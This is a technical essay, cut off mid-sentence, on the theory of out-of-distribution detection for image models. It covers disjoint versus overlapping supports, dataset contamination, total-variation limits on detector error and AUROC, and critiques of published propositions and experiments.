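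The term "perfectly align" is misleading. Two manifolds cross transversally at a point if their tangent directions there together span all D dimensions. Arjovsky and Bottou call two manifolds perfectly aligned if they meet at even one point where they do not cross transversally. Two curves in three-dimensional space that cross at a single point count as perfectly aligned, because their tangent lines cannot span three dimensions. The theorem therefore excludes this pair, even though a perfect discriminator exists for it. *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) instead calls two manifolds "positively aligned" if their intersection has positive measure, which is much closer to the condition for shared mass.

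Arjovsky and Bottou consider it safe to assume that manifolds never perfectly align in practice, because an arbitrarily small random shift of both removes any such alignment with probability one. Even then, their theorem establishes only that the distributions are mutually singular, not that their supports are disjoint. They use "support" for any set that holds all the probability, which lets them exclude the intersection. If the support is defined as a closed set, it still includes the intersection.

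*From GAN to WGAN* (2019) omits the conditions and argues that two distributions on low-dimensional manifolds are "almost certainly gonna be disjoint". The crossing circles are a counterexample, since both are low-dimensional and no small shift separates them.

Perfect separation also doesn't imply that two distributions are far apart. Under the theorem's conditions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, their largest possible values, however close the manifolds are. A generator whose images all differed from real ones by a millionth of a grey level could still meet these conditions.

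To test the theory, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and then trained a new discriminator. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even with the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked very good. They concluded that the distributions lack ordinary densities. However, two distributions with ordinary densities and very little shared mass would give much the same results. The discriminator also learned from examples of both distributions, whereas an OOD detector has examples only of P.

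### Why image datasets may not be in general position

In pixel space, shifting a dataset by a random vector means adding the same pattern of static to every picture. Real datasets do not differ in this way. They come from similar cameras and often show similar scenes, so the positions of their manifolds are related.

Le Lan and Dinh describe some of the processing pictures go through before they reach a model. Manufacturers tuned film and sensors to a standard test portrait, the "Shirley card", and the makers of datasets shrink photographs to an arbitrary size. Pictures that share this processing also share constraints, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours. Blank regions are another constraint. If two collections of 28 by 28 pictures both have a black margin four pixels wide, both lie in the 400-dimensional space of the central 20 by 20 pixels.

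Suppose that all photographs of a given size lie on one manifold of dimension k. The relevant count is then d₁ + d₂ − k, which doesn't depend on the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space. If k were 40, for example, datasets of dimension 26 and 19 could meet in a set of dimension 5, which would still have probability zero under both distributions. But if both datasets had dimension k, they could share mass, depending on what the pictures show. They would then be like two overlapping regions on the surface of a globe, which no small shift along the surface would separate.

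A picture that both sources can produce, such as a uniform grey one, does not raise a detector's error rate if its probability is zero. Errors become unavoidable when both sources produce the same picture with positive probability. For example, if a faulty shutter makes 1% of the pictures from each source completely black, a detector that accepts black pictures misses 1% of the out-of-distribution inputs, and one that flags them rejects 1% of the in-distribution inputs. The third condition of Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem excludes such cases.

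Kamkari and colleagues find it "extremely plausible" that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common. This is plausible because the two datasets contain pictures of different things, and their low dimension adds little support. Kamkari and colleagues also worry that intersecting manifolds would make detection ill-posed, but this applies only if the distributions share probability mass.

### What Gaussian noise changes

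Le Lan and Dinh accept that one can assume CIFAR-10 and SVHN to be disjoint. But they object that any Gaussian noise in either distribution, however slight, spreads that distribution's support over all of pixel space, just as noise spread the circles' support over the plane. They therefore recommend being sceptical about complete disjointness, and their theorems on changing coordinates assume a density that is positive everywhere.

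Adding noise can make the supports overlap. If only one distribution is noisy, the other still lies on its manifold, and the two share no mass, just as a uniform distribution on a square shares none with one on a segment inside it. If both are noisy, they share mass, and no detector can separate them perfectly.

The best possible error can still be tiny. Suppose that P is a single image a plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and that Q is another image b plus the same kind of noise. If the two are equally common, the best detector chooses whichever of a and b is nearer to the input. It errs only when the noise along the line between them exceeds half their distance Δ. Noise along any single direction has standard deviation σ, so the probability of error is

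Φ(−Δ/(2σ)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

| Distance between the images | Best possible error |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 16% |
| 4σ | 2.3% |
| 6σ | 0.13% |
| 10σ | 0.00003%, or about 3 in 10 million |

Pictures of different scenes are usually much farther apart than this. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of one grey level on the 0–255 scale, and the values of two CIFAR-sized pictures typically differ by 20 levels, the distance between the pictures is about 20 × √3,072, or 1,109σ. The best possible error is then below 10^(−60,000). The distributions still share mass mathematically, but a detector that knew both pictures would never confuse them in practice.

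The result changes only moderately when there are many possible images. If Q contains a million images, each at least Δ from every image in P, the probability of mistaking a draw from P for a foreign input is at most a million times the error for one pair. For Δ = 14σ, this bound is about one in a million.

A detector built from P alone needs a larger distance between the images a and b. Without the direction of b, the best it can do is measure how far the input is from a. In 3,072 dimensions, noise alone moves a picture by about 55σ, and a noisy foreign picture centred 10σ away is typically about 56σ from a. The AUROC is then only about 0.81, whereas a detector that also uses b has an AUROC of practically 1, because the two distributions barely overlap.

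Noise also increases detection error more when the supports touch. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 blurs the segment in the unit square, the lowest possible error, averaged over false alarms and misses, is about 3%. With a standard deviation of 0.001, it is about 0.4%. The best detector now flags a strip around the segment, and that strip contains some ordinary draws from P.

Arjovsky and Bottou propose adding noise. If X lies on a manifold and ε is Gaussian noise, then X + ε has an ordinary density, which is the average of Gaussian bumps centred on the points of the manifold. Adding this noise to both real and generated images makes two nearby distributions overlap almost completely, so the discriminator is no longer perfect and the generator has a gradient to follow. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that with little noise, the density is still extremely peaked around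 the manifold.

### Images as whole numbers

Computers usually store each colour value of a picture as one of 256 whole numbers, so there are 256^3,072, or about 10^7,398, possible pictures of CIFAR-10's size. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues treat this finite set as a manifold of dimension zero, so counting dimensions cannot show whether two datasets overlap.

If only finitely many pictures are possible, any picture in both supports has positive probability under both distributions. On a grid of 256 by 256 points, for example, the segment becomes a row of 256 points with probability 1/256 under P, so flagging that row causes false alarms on about 0.4% of draws from P. If the supports have no picture in common, they are at least one grey level apart.

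Storing pixel values as whole numbers does not guarantee such a gap. If a camera adds Gaussian noise before rounding, every possible picture has positive probability. The number of levels also matters. Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices of discretisation can determine whether two similar inputs count as identical. Storing 16 levels instead of 256 merges each block of 16 neighbouring values into one, so two different pictures can become the same. This merging can create probability mass shared by the two distributions, but cannot remove mass they already share.

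Normalizing flows need continuous data, so researchers commonly add noise to the stored values (dequantization). Uniform dequantization adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each value, which spreads each picture over its own unit cube in the 3,072-dimensional space. Rounding every value down recovers the original picture with probability one. If P and Q had no pictures in common before, they share no mass afterwards, although their supports may touch where two cubes are adjacent. Both distributions now have full dimension and ordinary densities, but they are still perfectly separable.

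Gaussian noise does not keep the pictures in separate cubes. Noise centred on the middle of a cube, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a level, pushes about 5% of a picture's 3,072 values (about 140) into a neighbouring cell, so rounding down almost never recovers the original.

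## Do real in- and out-of-distribution datasets overlap?

Counting dimensions cannot show whether two particular datasets overlap, so the case for disjoint supports depends on what their images depict. Zhang and colleagues and Kamkari and colleagues both find it plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN share no images, but Zhang and colleagues also call the assumption untestable. They do not explain why, but a short statistical argument supports their claim.

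### Why samples cannot settle the question

If two datasets share no pictures, that is only weak evidence that their distributions don't overlap. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 would also share hardly any pictures, even though they come from the same distribution.

A sample also cannot rule out a very small overlap. Suppose the distributions behind CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports. A mixture that draws from the SVHN distribution once in a billion times, and from the CIFAR-10 distribution otherwise, has a support that contains every SVHN house number. Yet 60,000 draws from this mixture have a 99.994% probability of including no house numbers. At 95% confidence, 60,000 draws without a house number show only that house numbers have a probability below about 1 in 20,000.

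Overlap is also hard to prove from samples. Imagine two datasets drawn from the same distribution. We could toss a coin for each of the 10^7,398 possible pictures, then allow only the pictures that got heads in the first dataset and only those that got tails in the second. The supports would now be disjoint, but we could not detect the change from any realistic sample. Only a picture that appeared in both datasets could rule out such a split.

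Samples can put an upper bound on the probability mass that two datasets share, because shared mass causes errors in any classifier, even one trained on examples of both. Whether the overlap is exactly zero depends on how people collected the pictures. Someone collecting pictures of animals and vehicles would have no reason to keep one of a house number, but might keep a close-up of the number on a truck's door, which could look like a picture of a house number.

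### New classes and new appearances

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, distinguish two kinds of change between training and use. In a semantic shift, the new pictures belong to classes missing from the training data, such as zebras for a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the pictures look different, perhaps because of blur or a new camera.

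"Support" can mean a set of labels or a set of pictures. Disjoint sets of labels are easy to choose, but they don't guarantee disjoint sets of pictures, as some examples from ImageNet show.

| In-distribution | Compared with | Labels | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | different | very probably separate |
| ImageNet's "lakeside" class | ImageNet's "basin" class | different | shared |
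| ImageNet photographs | sketches of the same kinds of object | same | largely separate |
| ImageNet photographs | new photographs of the same kinds of object | same | shared |

Yang and colleagues report that many "lakeside" and "basin" pictures are visually indistinguishable and that either label would fit them.

A formal definition of out-of-distribution data can hide this problem. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, defines Q as out-of-distribution relative to P if, for every δ below 1, some region has probability above δ under Q and below every positive ε under P. This is equivalent to mutual singularity. The regions consist of picture-label pairs, so the same picture labelled "basin" and labelled "lakeside" counts as two different pairs. P and Q can therefore meet the definition while producing identical pictures, which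 a detector could not separate because it receives no label.

Density-based detection would be perfect if the in- and out-of-distribution supports, which are sets of images, were disjoint. If a set of photographs includes dogs but sketches lie outside its support, the true density is zero at a sketch of a dog, and a perfect density model would flag it. Someone who only wants to find new classes would count that as a false alarm.

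Detectors built on classifiers also respond to appearance. The simplest one scores a picture by its maximum softmax probability, the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. On ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD v1.5 reports an AUROC of 0.76 for this detector when it has to distinguish pictures of the 1,000 known classes from similar pictures of other classes. When blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes also count as in-distribution, the AUROC falls to 0.61.

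Yang and colleagues compared pictures of new classes with restyled pictures of known classes. They matched the two sets by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K picture, measured with the features of a separately trained network. Recent detectors flagged the restyled pictures more readily than the pictures of new classes. In one case, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but moved the picture's rank in two detectors by almost 40%.

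### Known objects in foreign test sets

Researchers usually test ImageNet-1K detectors on pictures from other collections, chosen because their labels are not among the 1,000 classes. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random pictures from each of twelve such test sets and counted those that showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases.

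If a share c of a test set is indistinguishable from in-distribution data, even a detector that ranks all other pictures perfectly has an AUROC of only 1 − c/2. The last column below applies this formula to the shares Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

| Test set | Pictures showing a known class | Highest AUROC if they score like in-distribution pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
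| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 0.73 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet-1K has a "hay" class. Other pictures contain an in-distribution object only incidentally, such as a plate beside a table knife.

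Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how often detectors accepted out-of-distribution pictures at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution ones. With a vision transformer as the classifier, removing the contaminated pictures sometimes more than halved this error rate. On the Species dataset, it fell by 25.6 percentage points for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training data.

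Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between detectors as well as their individual scores. In one image, the vision transformer recognised some oranges behind a flying fox, and the benchmark counted its high confidence as an error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence for the same image, and the benchmark counted this as a correct out-of-distribution detection.

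These counts are good evidence that the supports overlap when the classes themselves do. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class's keywords and had people check the results, so a picture of a hayfield could easily have entered the "hay" class. The evidence is weaker for objects that are incidental to the image, because a search for oranges would rarely return a portrait of a flying fox.

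Several groups have since built cleaner test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and checked every picture. Yang and colleagues selected 31,807 pictures from 637 classes for ImageNet-OOD. They first removed all living things and any class that contains, or belongs to, a known class, then spent 26 hours on manual checks.

*OpenOOD* (2022) removed 2,502 images from TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with smaller images, because their subjects overlapped with CIFAR-100. But OpenOOD v1.5 still uses SSB-hard as one of its two most difficult test sets for ImageNet-1K, along with NINCO, and its main score averages the results on both.

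Cleaning makes a benchmark fairer, but it also enforces by hand much of the separation that the theory assumes. A deployed detector receives uncleaned images. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) suggests that practical methods may succeed partly because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

### Pictures with both a known and an unknown object

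The picture of the flying fox among the oranges is in-distribution under the rule that Bitterwolf and colleagues use, because a picture is out-of-distribution only if it shows no known object, even in the background. That rule is reasonable for a classifier that should name whatever it recognises. A car's vision system might need the opposite rule, because an unfamiliar animal on the road matters even when a familiar lamp post is also in view. Whether a picture is in-distribution can therefore depend on the detector's purpose.

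Whichever rule applies, there may be no gap between the two sets. If a camera turns slowly until the last orange leaves the frame, its pictures pass from in-distribution to out-of-distribution in steps limited only by the rounding of pixel values. If both sources can produce such pictures, their supports touch or come extremely close, even if no picture belongs to both. Theorems that require a fixed distance between the supports would then not apply, or would apply only with a tiny distance.

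### Similar classes

Researchers call a pair of datasets near-OOD if the out-of-distribution images resemble the training data, and far-OOD if they differ greatly. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of animals, plants and objects, CIFAR-10 is near-OOD and SVHN is far-OOD. Both CIFAR datasets come from the same collection of tiny images, so their images look similar even though their classes differ.

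Detectors score much lower on near pairs, but Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give reason to doubt that this shows the supports overlap. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, the best earlier AUROC was about 0.85. They raised it to 0.96 with a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger set of labelled photographs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They also sorted a random mixture of the two datasets by eye and estimated their own AUROC at 0.96, without claiming that people could do no better.

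Fort and colleagues then gave the detector a few labelled examples from CIFAR-10. One image per class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. The test images were the same, so most of the earlier errors must have come from the detector's lack of information about the CIFAR-10 classes. The remaining errors could come from a small overlap, but they do not prove one.

Fort and colleagues also used a pretrained model on a benchmark of genome sequences, where ten examples per class raised the AUROC only from 0.77 to 0.86. Overlap could explain more of the error on this benchmark, but the cause could also be a weaker model.

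The results on NINCO are another reason not to infer overlap from detection errors. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested accepted 98% of NINCO's pictures of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, usually because the classifier mistook them for sea lions. But a classifier that had learned a "fur seal" class recognised 92% of the same pictures.

Genuine overlap is more likely where people cannot tell the classes apart either. Yang and colleagues say that violas and violins look almost identical unless you compare their sizes side by side. They also note that nearly all pictures in ImageNet's "aqualung" class show a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a class in ImageNet-1K.

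The difference between near and far pairs persists in recent work. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, with CIFAR-100 again as the in-distribution dataset. Its method reaches an AUROC of 0.9997 against MNIST's handwritten digits but 0.84 against CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues had reached 0.95 on the CIFAR pair by giving CLIP the names of the out-of-distribution classes, which again suggests that the difficulty comes more from missing information than from overlap.

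### What detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Some measure whether the input's features lie far from those of the training data, and others whether a classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Either measure can be misleading even when the in- and out-of-distribution images do not overlap at all.

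Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. Training did not require the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A network can give two different pictures the same features, so overlap among features does not imply overlap among pictures.

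To estimate how much information the features retain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no detector using those features can avoid. For ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD, the gap was above 0.05 even with DINOv2, a large network trained on images from the internet. A more flexible classifier might reduce the gap, and the gap does not necessarily apply to detectors that use the pixels.

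Detectors based on label uncertainty fail in a different way. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several known classes, so a classifier should be uncertain about their labels even though they are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues tested how well these detectors separate such pictures from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues' example of the "striped" class of Textures is less convincing. The detectors performed close to chance on this class, which Li and colleagues present as out-of-distribution images that receive confident labels. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that its images often show zebras, and "zebra" is an ImageNet-1K class, so some of the confident labels were probably correct.

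Li and colleagues extend their criticism to generative models, because an input's density under the training distribution does not determine how likely it is under another distribution. In their example, P is a Gaussian centred at 0 and Q is a Gaussian centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of P gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Scoring them by the density of a Gaussian centred very far to the left gives 0.92, although that Gaussian is a terrible model of P, because smaller values then get higher scores, which is the best way to separate this pair.

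They found similar conflicts in trained models. When they fitted Gaussians to ImageNet features and then deliberately made the fit worse, detection steadily improved. Among normalizing flows trained on celebrity faces, those that assigned higher likelihood to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution.

The Gaussian example depends on overlap, since both densities are positive on the whole line. If the supports were disjoint, no score could beat the true density of P, so the criticism is correct in general but does not refute density-based detection in that case. For trained models, the experiments with features and faces do not show whether the conflict comes from overlap or from errors in the fitted densities.

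### Anomalies inside the training distribution

In some applications, the inputs to flag are outliers, or anomalies: rare members of the training distribution itself.

Suppose that a bank trains a model on past card payments and that 0.1% of them are frauds that nobody noticed. If N is the distribution of honest payments and A that of frauds, then

P = 0.999 N + 0.001 A, and Q = A.

The support of Q lies inside the support of P, so the two cannot be disjoint. The supports also overlap when an archive of supposedly healthy scans includes a few with undiagnosed tumours.

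This kind of overlap doesn't necessarily make detection difficult. If N and A share no mass, a detector that flags exactly the region where frauds lie will catch all of them and flag only 0.1% of draws from P. Its AUROC is 0.9995, and its "false alarms" are the frauds that the bank had missed. But a detector based only on the density of P cannot identify frauds as inputs of zero density, because frauds have positive density under P too. If fraudsters also imitate honest payments, N and A share mass and some errors become unavoidable.

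### Models trained on web-scale data

All the cases so far assume that we can specify P. That is harder for a model that learns from a large part of the web and then goes through further stages of training. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore gives each training stage its own distribution and support, so an input can be out-of-distribution for one stage but in-distribution for another.

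Fort and colleagues' vision transformer, for example, was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. ImageNet-21k contains aeroplanes, so the model had already been trained on this CIFAR-10 subject before fine-tuning, although CIFAR-100 has no aeroplane class. We therefore have to specify which training stage claims (b) and (c) refer to.

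For language models, *AP-OOD* (2026) lists three obstacles to applying OOD detection: the training data are proprietary, they are so broad that examples outside them are hard to find, and training in several phases makes it unclear what counts as in-distribution. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution data as blurry for models trained on web-scale text.

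Developers can avoid some of this ambiguity by defining P as a narrower domain, such as the questions a customer-service model should answer. Inputs from outside that domain may be ordinary in the pretraining data, so low density under the whole training corpus is no longer the right criterion. If P is the whole corpus and its owner keeps it secret, outsiders cannot check whether the corpus contains a supposedly out-of-distribution test set.

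## What can a detector achieve when the distributions overlap?

If P and Q share mass, some inputs could have come from either, and no detector can classify all of them correctly. Kamkari and colleagues call this situation "ill-posed", which could mean that some errors are unavoidable, that a shared input has no correct label, or that the answer depends on how the data are represented. These are separate problems, and shared mass does not cause all of them.

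### What "ill-posed" can mean

Unavoidable error is the mildest of these problems. When two distributions overlap, there is still a best possible detector, but its error rate is above zero. Similarly, a blood test can't perfectly separate patients from healthy people if both can have the same test results.

A missing label is a problem with how one defines the task. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask for a classifier that puts every draw from P into its correct class and reports every draw from Q as out-of-distribution. If both distributions can produce the picture x, the classifier would have to give two answers to the same input, which no function can do. The contradiction disappears if the label belongs to the source of a draw and not to the picture itself. When a share π of all inputs comes from Q, the probability that x is one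 of them is

π q(x) / [ (1 − π) p(x) + π q(x) ],

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. A detector can report this probability or choose the likelier source. Fang and colleagues themselves evaluate classifiers by their average loss, which remains well defined when the distributions overlap.

Kamkari and colleagues cite Le Lan and Dinh for their remark, but Le Lan and Dinh use "ill-posed" in a different sense. They argue that density cannot determine which inputs are outliers without prior knowledge about the anomalies, because rewriting the data in other coordinates can change which inputs have low density. Overlap does not cause this problem. The error that overlap makes unavoidable is the same in all coordinate systems, because an invertible change of coordinates turns every detector into an equivalent one that makes the same mistakes.

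### The smallest possible error

Suppose that a detector flags every input in some set A. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), and the share of foreign inputs it misses is 1 − Q(A). The two rates add up to

1 − [ Q(A) − P(A) ].

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A | P(A) − Q(A) |.

The sum of the two error rates is therefore at least 1 − TV. If half of the inputs come from each distribution, the overall error is half of that sum, so the smallest possible error is (1 − TV)/2. A detector reaches this minimum by flagging the inputs where q(x) > p(x). The minimum also equals half the area that lies under both density curves, ½ ∫ min(p, q) dμ, where p and q are densities with respect to μ.

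Even if a detector flags doubtful inputs at random, the share of foreign inputs it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains this limit in a study of software for spotting machine-written essays. For example, with a TV of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no detector can catch more than 55% of foreign inputs.

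If P and Q are identical, TV is 0 and the best detector does no better than a coin toss. TV is 1 exactly when P and Q are mutually singular, as Rinaldo and Kim (2015) state in their lecture notes *Topics in High Dimensional Statistics II*, so perfect detection is possible in exactly that case.

Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. Both densities equal 1 on [0.5, 1], so their overlap has area 0.5. TV is therefore 0.5, and the smallest possible error is 0.25, which several thresholds achieve. Bates and Tecchio (2024) work through the same example at twice the scale in *Modern Mathematical Statistics*.

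| Flag x above | False alarms | Missed foreign inputs | Error with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |

Moving the threshold between 0.5 and 1 reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The best choice depends on how common foreign inputs are and how harmful each kind of error is. If only 1% of inputs are foreign, a threshold of 1 gives the lowest overall error, 0.5%, but misses half of the foreign inputs.

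### The best AUROC

The best possible AUROC in the uniform example is 0.875. A random draw from P and a random draw from Q both land in [0.5, 1] with probability one quarter. The two distributions are identical there, so any score ranks such a pair correctly only half the time, counting ties as half. The best score ranks every other pair correctly, which gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

A general upper bound follows from the limit on detection at each false-alarm rate. If the share of foreign inputs caught is never more than TV above the false-alarm rate, the area under the curve satisfies

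AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2 = 1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) apply this bound to distinguishing human from machine-written text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They write that a detector based on the ratio of the two densities attains the bound for any pair of distributions. Such a detector always attains the smallest sum of error rates at one threshold, but its AUROC can be below the bound. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres at 0 and 2, TV is 0.68 and the bound is 0.95, while the best AUROC is 0.92. The uniform example attains its bound because every threshold between 0.5 and 1 has the smallest sum of error rates.

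The bound also means that a good detection result limits how much the distributions can overlap. If a detector has AUROC a, then 1 − TV is at most √(2(1 − a)). Fort and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.995 on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 with a detector given ten labelled examples of each foreign class. Ignoring sampling error, the total variation distance between the two image distributions must then be at least 0.9, so the smallest possible error is at most 5% and could be far lower.

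### When overlapping supports force errors

Zhang and colleagues state the link between overlap and error as a proposition. It says that if a draw from Q has positive probability of landing in the support of P, every test has a non-zero probability of error. Their proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some rule separates P from Q perfectly, accepting an input when its score lies in a set Φ.
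2. The set Φ must then contain the scores of all points in the support of P.
3. Some draws from Q land in the support of P, so their scores lie in Φ too.
4. The rule accepts those draws, so it is not perfect.

Step 2 is too strong. A perfect detector has to accept draws from P with probability one, but it can reject a part of the support that has probability zero under P. The segment inside the square is a counterexample, since every draw from Q lands in the support of P and a perfect detector still exists.

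A detector can have an error rate of zero even when the two distributions have the same support. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and let Q be a distribution on the rational numbers in that interval that gives each one positive probability. Every interval contains rational numbers, so the support of Q is also [0, 1]. But a draw from P is rational with probability zero, so a detector that flags exactly the rational numbers is wrong with probability zero.

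The proposition becomes correct if we measure both distributions against the same yardstick. Choose a measure μ with respect to which both P and Q have densities. One always exists, since the sum P + Q will do. Then:

- If the set where p(x) > 0 and q(x) > 0 has positive μ-measure, every test makes errors, and with equal shares its error is at least ½ ∫ min(p, q) dμ.
- If that set has μ-measure zero, P and Q are mutually singular and a perfect test exists.

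For the square and the segment, μ can be area plus length along the segment. The density of P is then 0 on the segment and 1 elsewhere in the square, while the density of Q is positive only on the segment. The densities are never positive at the same point, so the distributions do not overlap in this sense.

Fang and colleagues also define overlap between in- and out-of-distribution data this way. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* adopts their definition and concludes that no detector can be error-free for an overlapping pair. The original proposition is also correct if "support" means the set where p is positive and if Q has a density with respect to the same measure. These conditions can hold when a flow is compared with foreign images that have continuous noise added to their pixel values, but not when it is compared with images that lie exactly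 on a manifold.

Zhang and colleagues find it implausible that nobody could separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, so they use the proposition to argue that the two supports do not overlap. The argument is weak because the unavoidable error can be tiny even when the supports overlap. The once-in-a-billion mixture from the previous section has all the house numbers in its support, but its total variation distance from SVHN is 1 − 10⁻⁹, so the smallest possible error is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which no experiment could distinguish from zero.

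### How a wrong model can beat the true density

The smallest possible error is the error of the best detector that knows both P and Q. A detector that scores inputs by the density of P alone can do much worse. In the uniform example, p(x) is 1 everywhere on [0, 1], so this detector gives every draw from P the same score as a foreign input in [0.5, 1]. Its AUROC is 0.75, while a detector that knows both distributions can reach 0.875.

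A wrong model can close this gap. Suppose a badly fitted model has density 1.5 on [0, 0.5) and 0.5 on [0.5, 1]. It gives lower scores to the region where foreign inputs occur, and its AUROC is 0.875.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that scoring by the density ratio p(x)/q(x) gives the highest AUROC. If q is positive everywhere, one can define a model whose density is proportional to this ratio:

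p_θ(x) = (1/C) · p(x)/q(x), with C = ∫ p(x)/q(x) dx.

Scoring by this model's density is the same as scoring by the ratio, so no score, including the true density p, can do better.

A wrong model that differs from P is not always strictly better, though they say it is. Let P and Q be Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Normalizing p/q gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.15. This model differs from P but has the same AUROC, because both rank inputs by their distance from the centre. The wrong model is strictly better only if it changes the ranking in a way that affects detection for P and Q.

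C must also be finite for the construction to work. For the Gaussians centred at 0 and 2, the ratio grows without limit towards the left, so C is infinite and no model has a density proportional to the ratio. A model can still come close to the best possible AUROC of 0.92, as the Gaussian centred very far to the left did in Li and colleagues' example.

If the supports of P and Q are disjoint, a wrong model cannot detect out-of-distribution samples better than the true density does. If the supports overlap, it can, even when P and Q are mutually singular and so share no mass. In the example of the square and the segment, a model whose density dips along the segment does better than the true density.

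### The Glow and CelebA experiment

Testing the result on images requires knowing the true density, which nobody knows for photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the photographs with images generated by Glow, a normalizing flow already trained on CIFAR-10. They defined P as Glow's distribution, so they knew its density exactly.

They drew 40,000 pictures from this model and trained a second Glow on them. The second Glow had a quarter as many layers of one main type as the first, and they deliberately stopped training it after 50 passes through the data. The foreign data were photographs of celebrity faces from CelebA.

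| Density used as the score | Bits per dimension on pictures from P | AUROC against CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| True density (first Glow) | 3.45 | 0.96 |
| Second Glow | 3.67 | 0.98 |

Bits per dimension are the average of −log₂ p_θ(x) divided by the number of coordinates, so lower values mean a better fit. A difference of 0.22 adds up to 676 bits over 3,072 coordinates, so the second model's density for a typical picture from P is more than 10²⁰⁰ times too low. Its density for faces is too low by an even larger factor, which widens the gap between the two sets of scores and improves detection.

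The experiment shows that a worse density model can be a better detector, but it covers only one pair of distributions, and the same kind of misfit could just as easily hurt detection on another pair. It also does not measure how much the two distributions overlap. A classifier trained on both Glow's pictures and celebrity faces would probably separate them almost perfectly. If so, the true density has an AUROC below 1 mainly because it contains no information about Q.

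Zhang and colleagues infer that the supports overlap because the first Glow gives every CelebA picture positive density. This satisfies their proposition as worded, but it does not establish that the distributions share probability mass. If the faces lay exactly on a manifold with no volume, their distribution would be mutually singular with any flow's.

### Batches of inputs

All these limits apply to a detector that judges one input at a time. They become much less restrictive if several independent inputs are known to come from the same source. In the uniform example, an input below 0.5 proves that the source is P, and one above 1 proves that it is Q. The source remains uncertain only if every input lands in [0.5, 1], which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ for n inputs from either source. The smallest possible error is therefore

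½ · 2⁻ⁿ,

which is 0.25 for one input, about 0.016 for five and about 0.0005 for ten.

Chakraborty and colleagues give the general rule. If Pⁿ and Qⁿ are the distributions of n independent draws from P and Q, then

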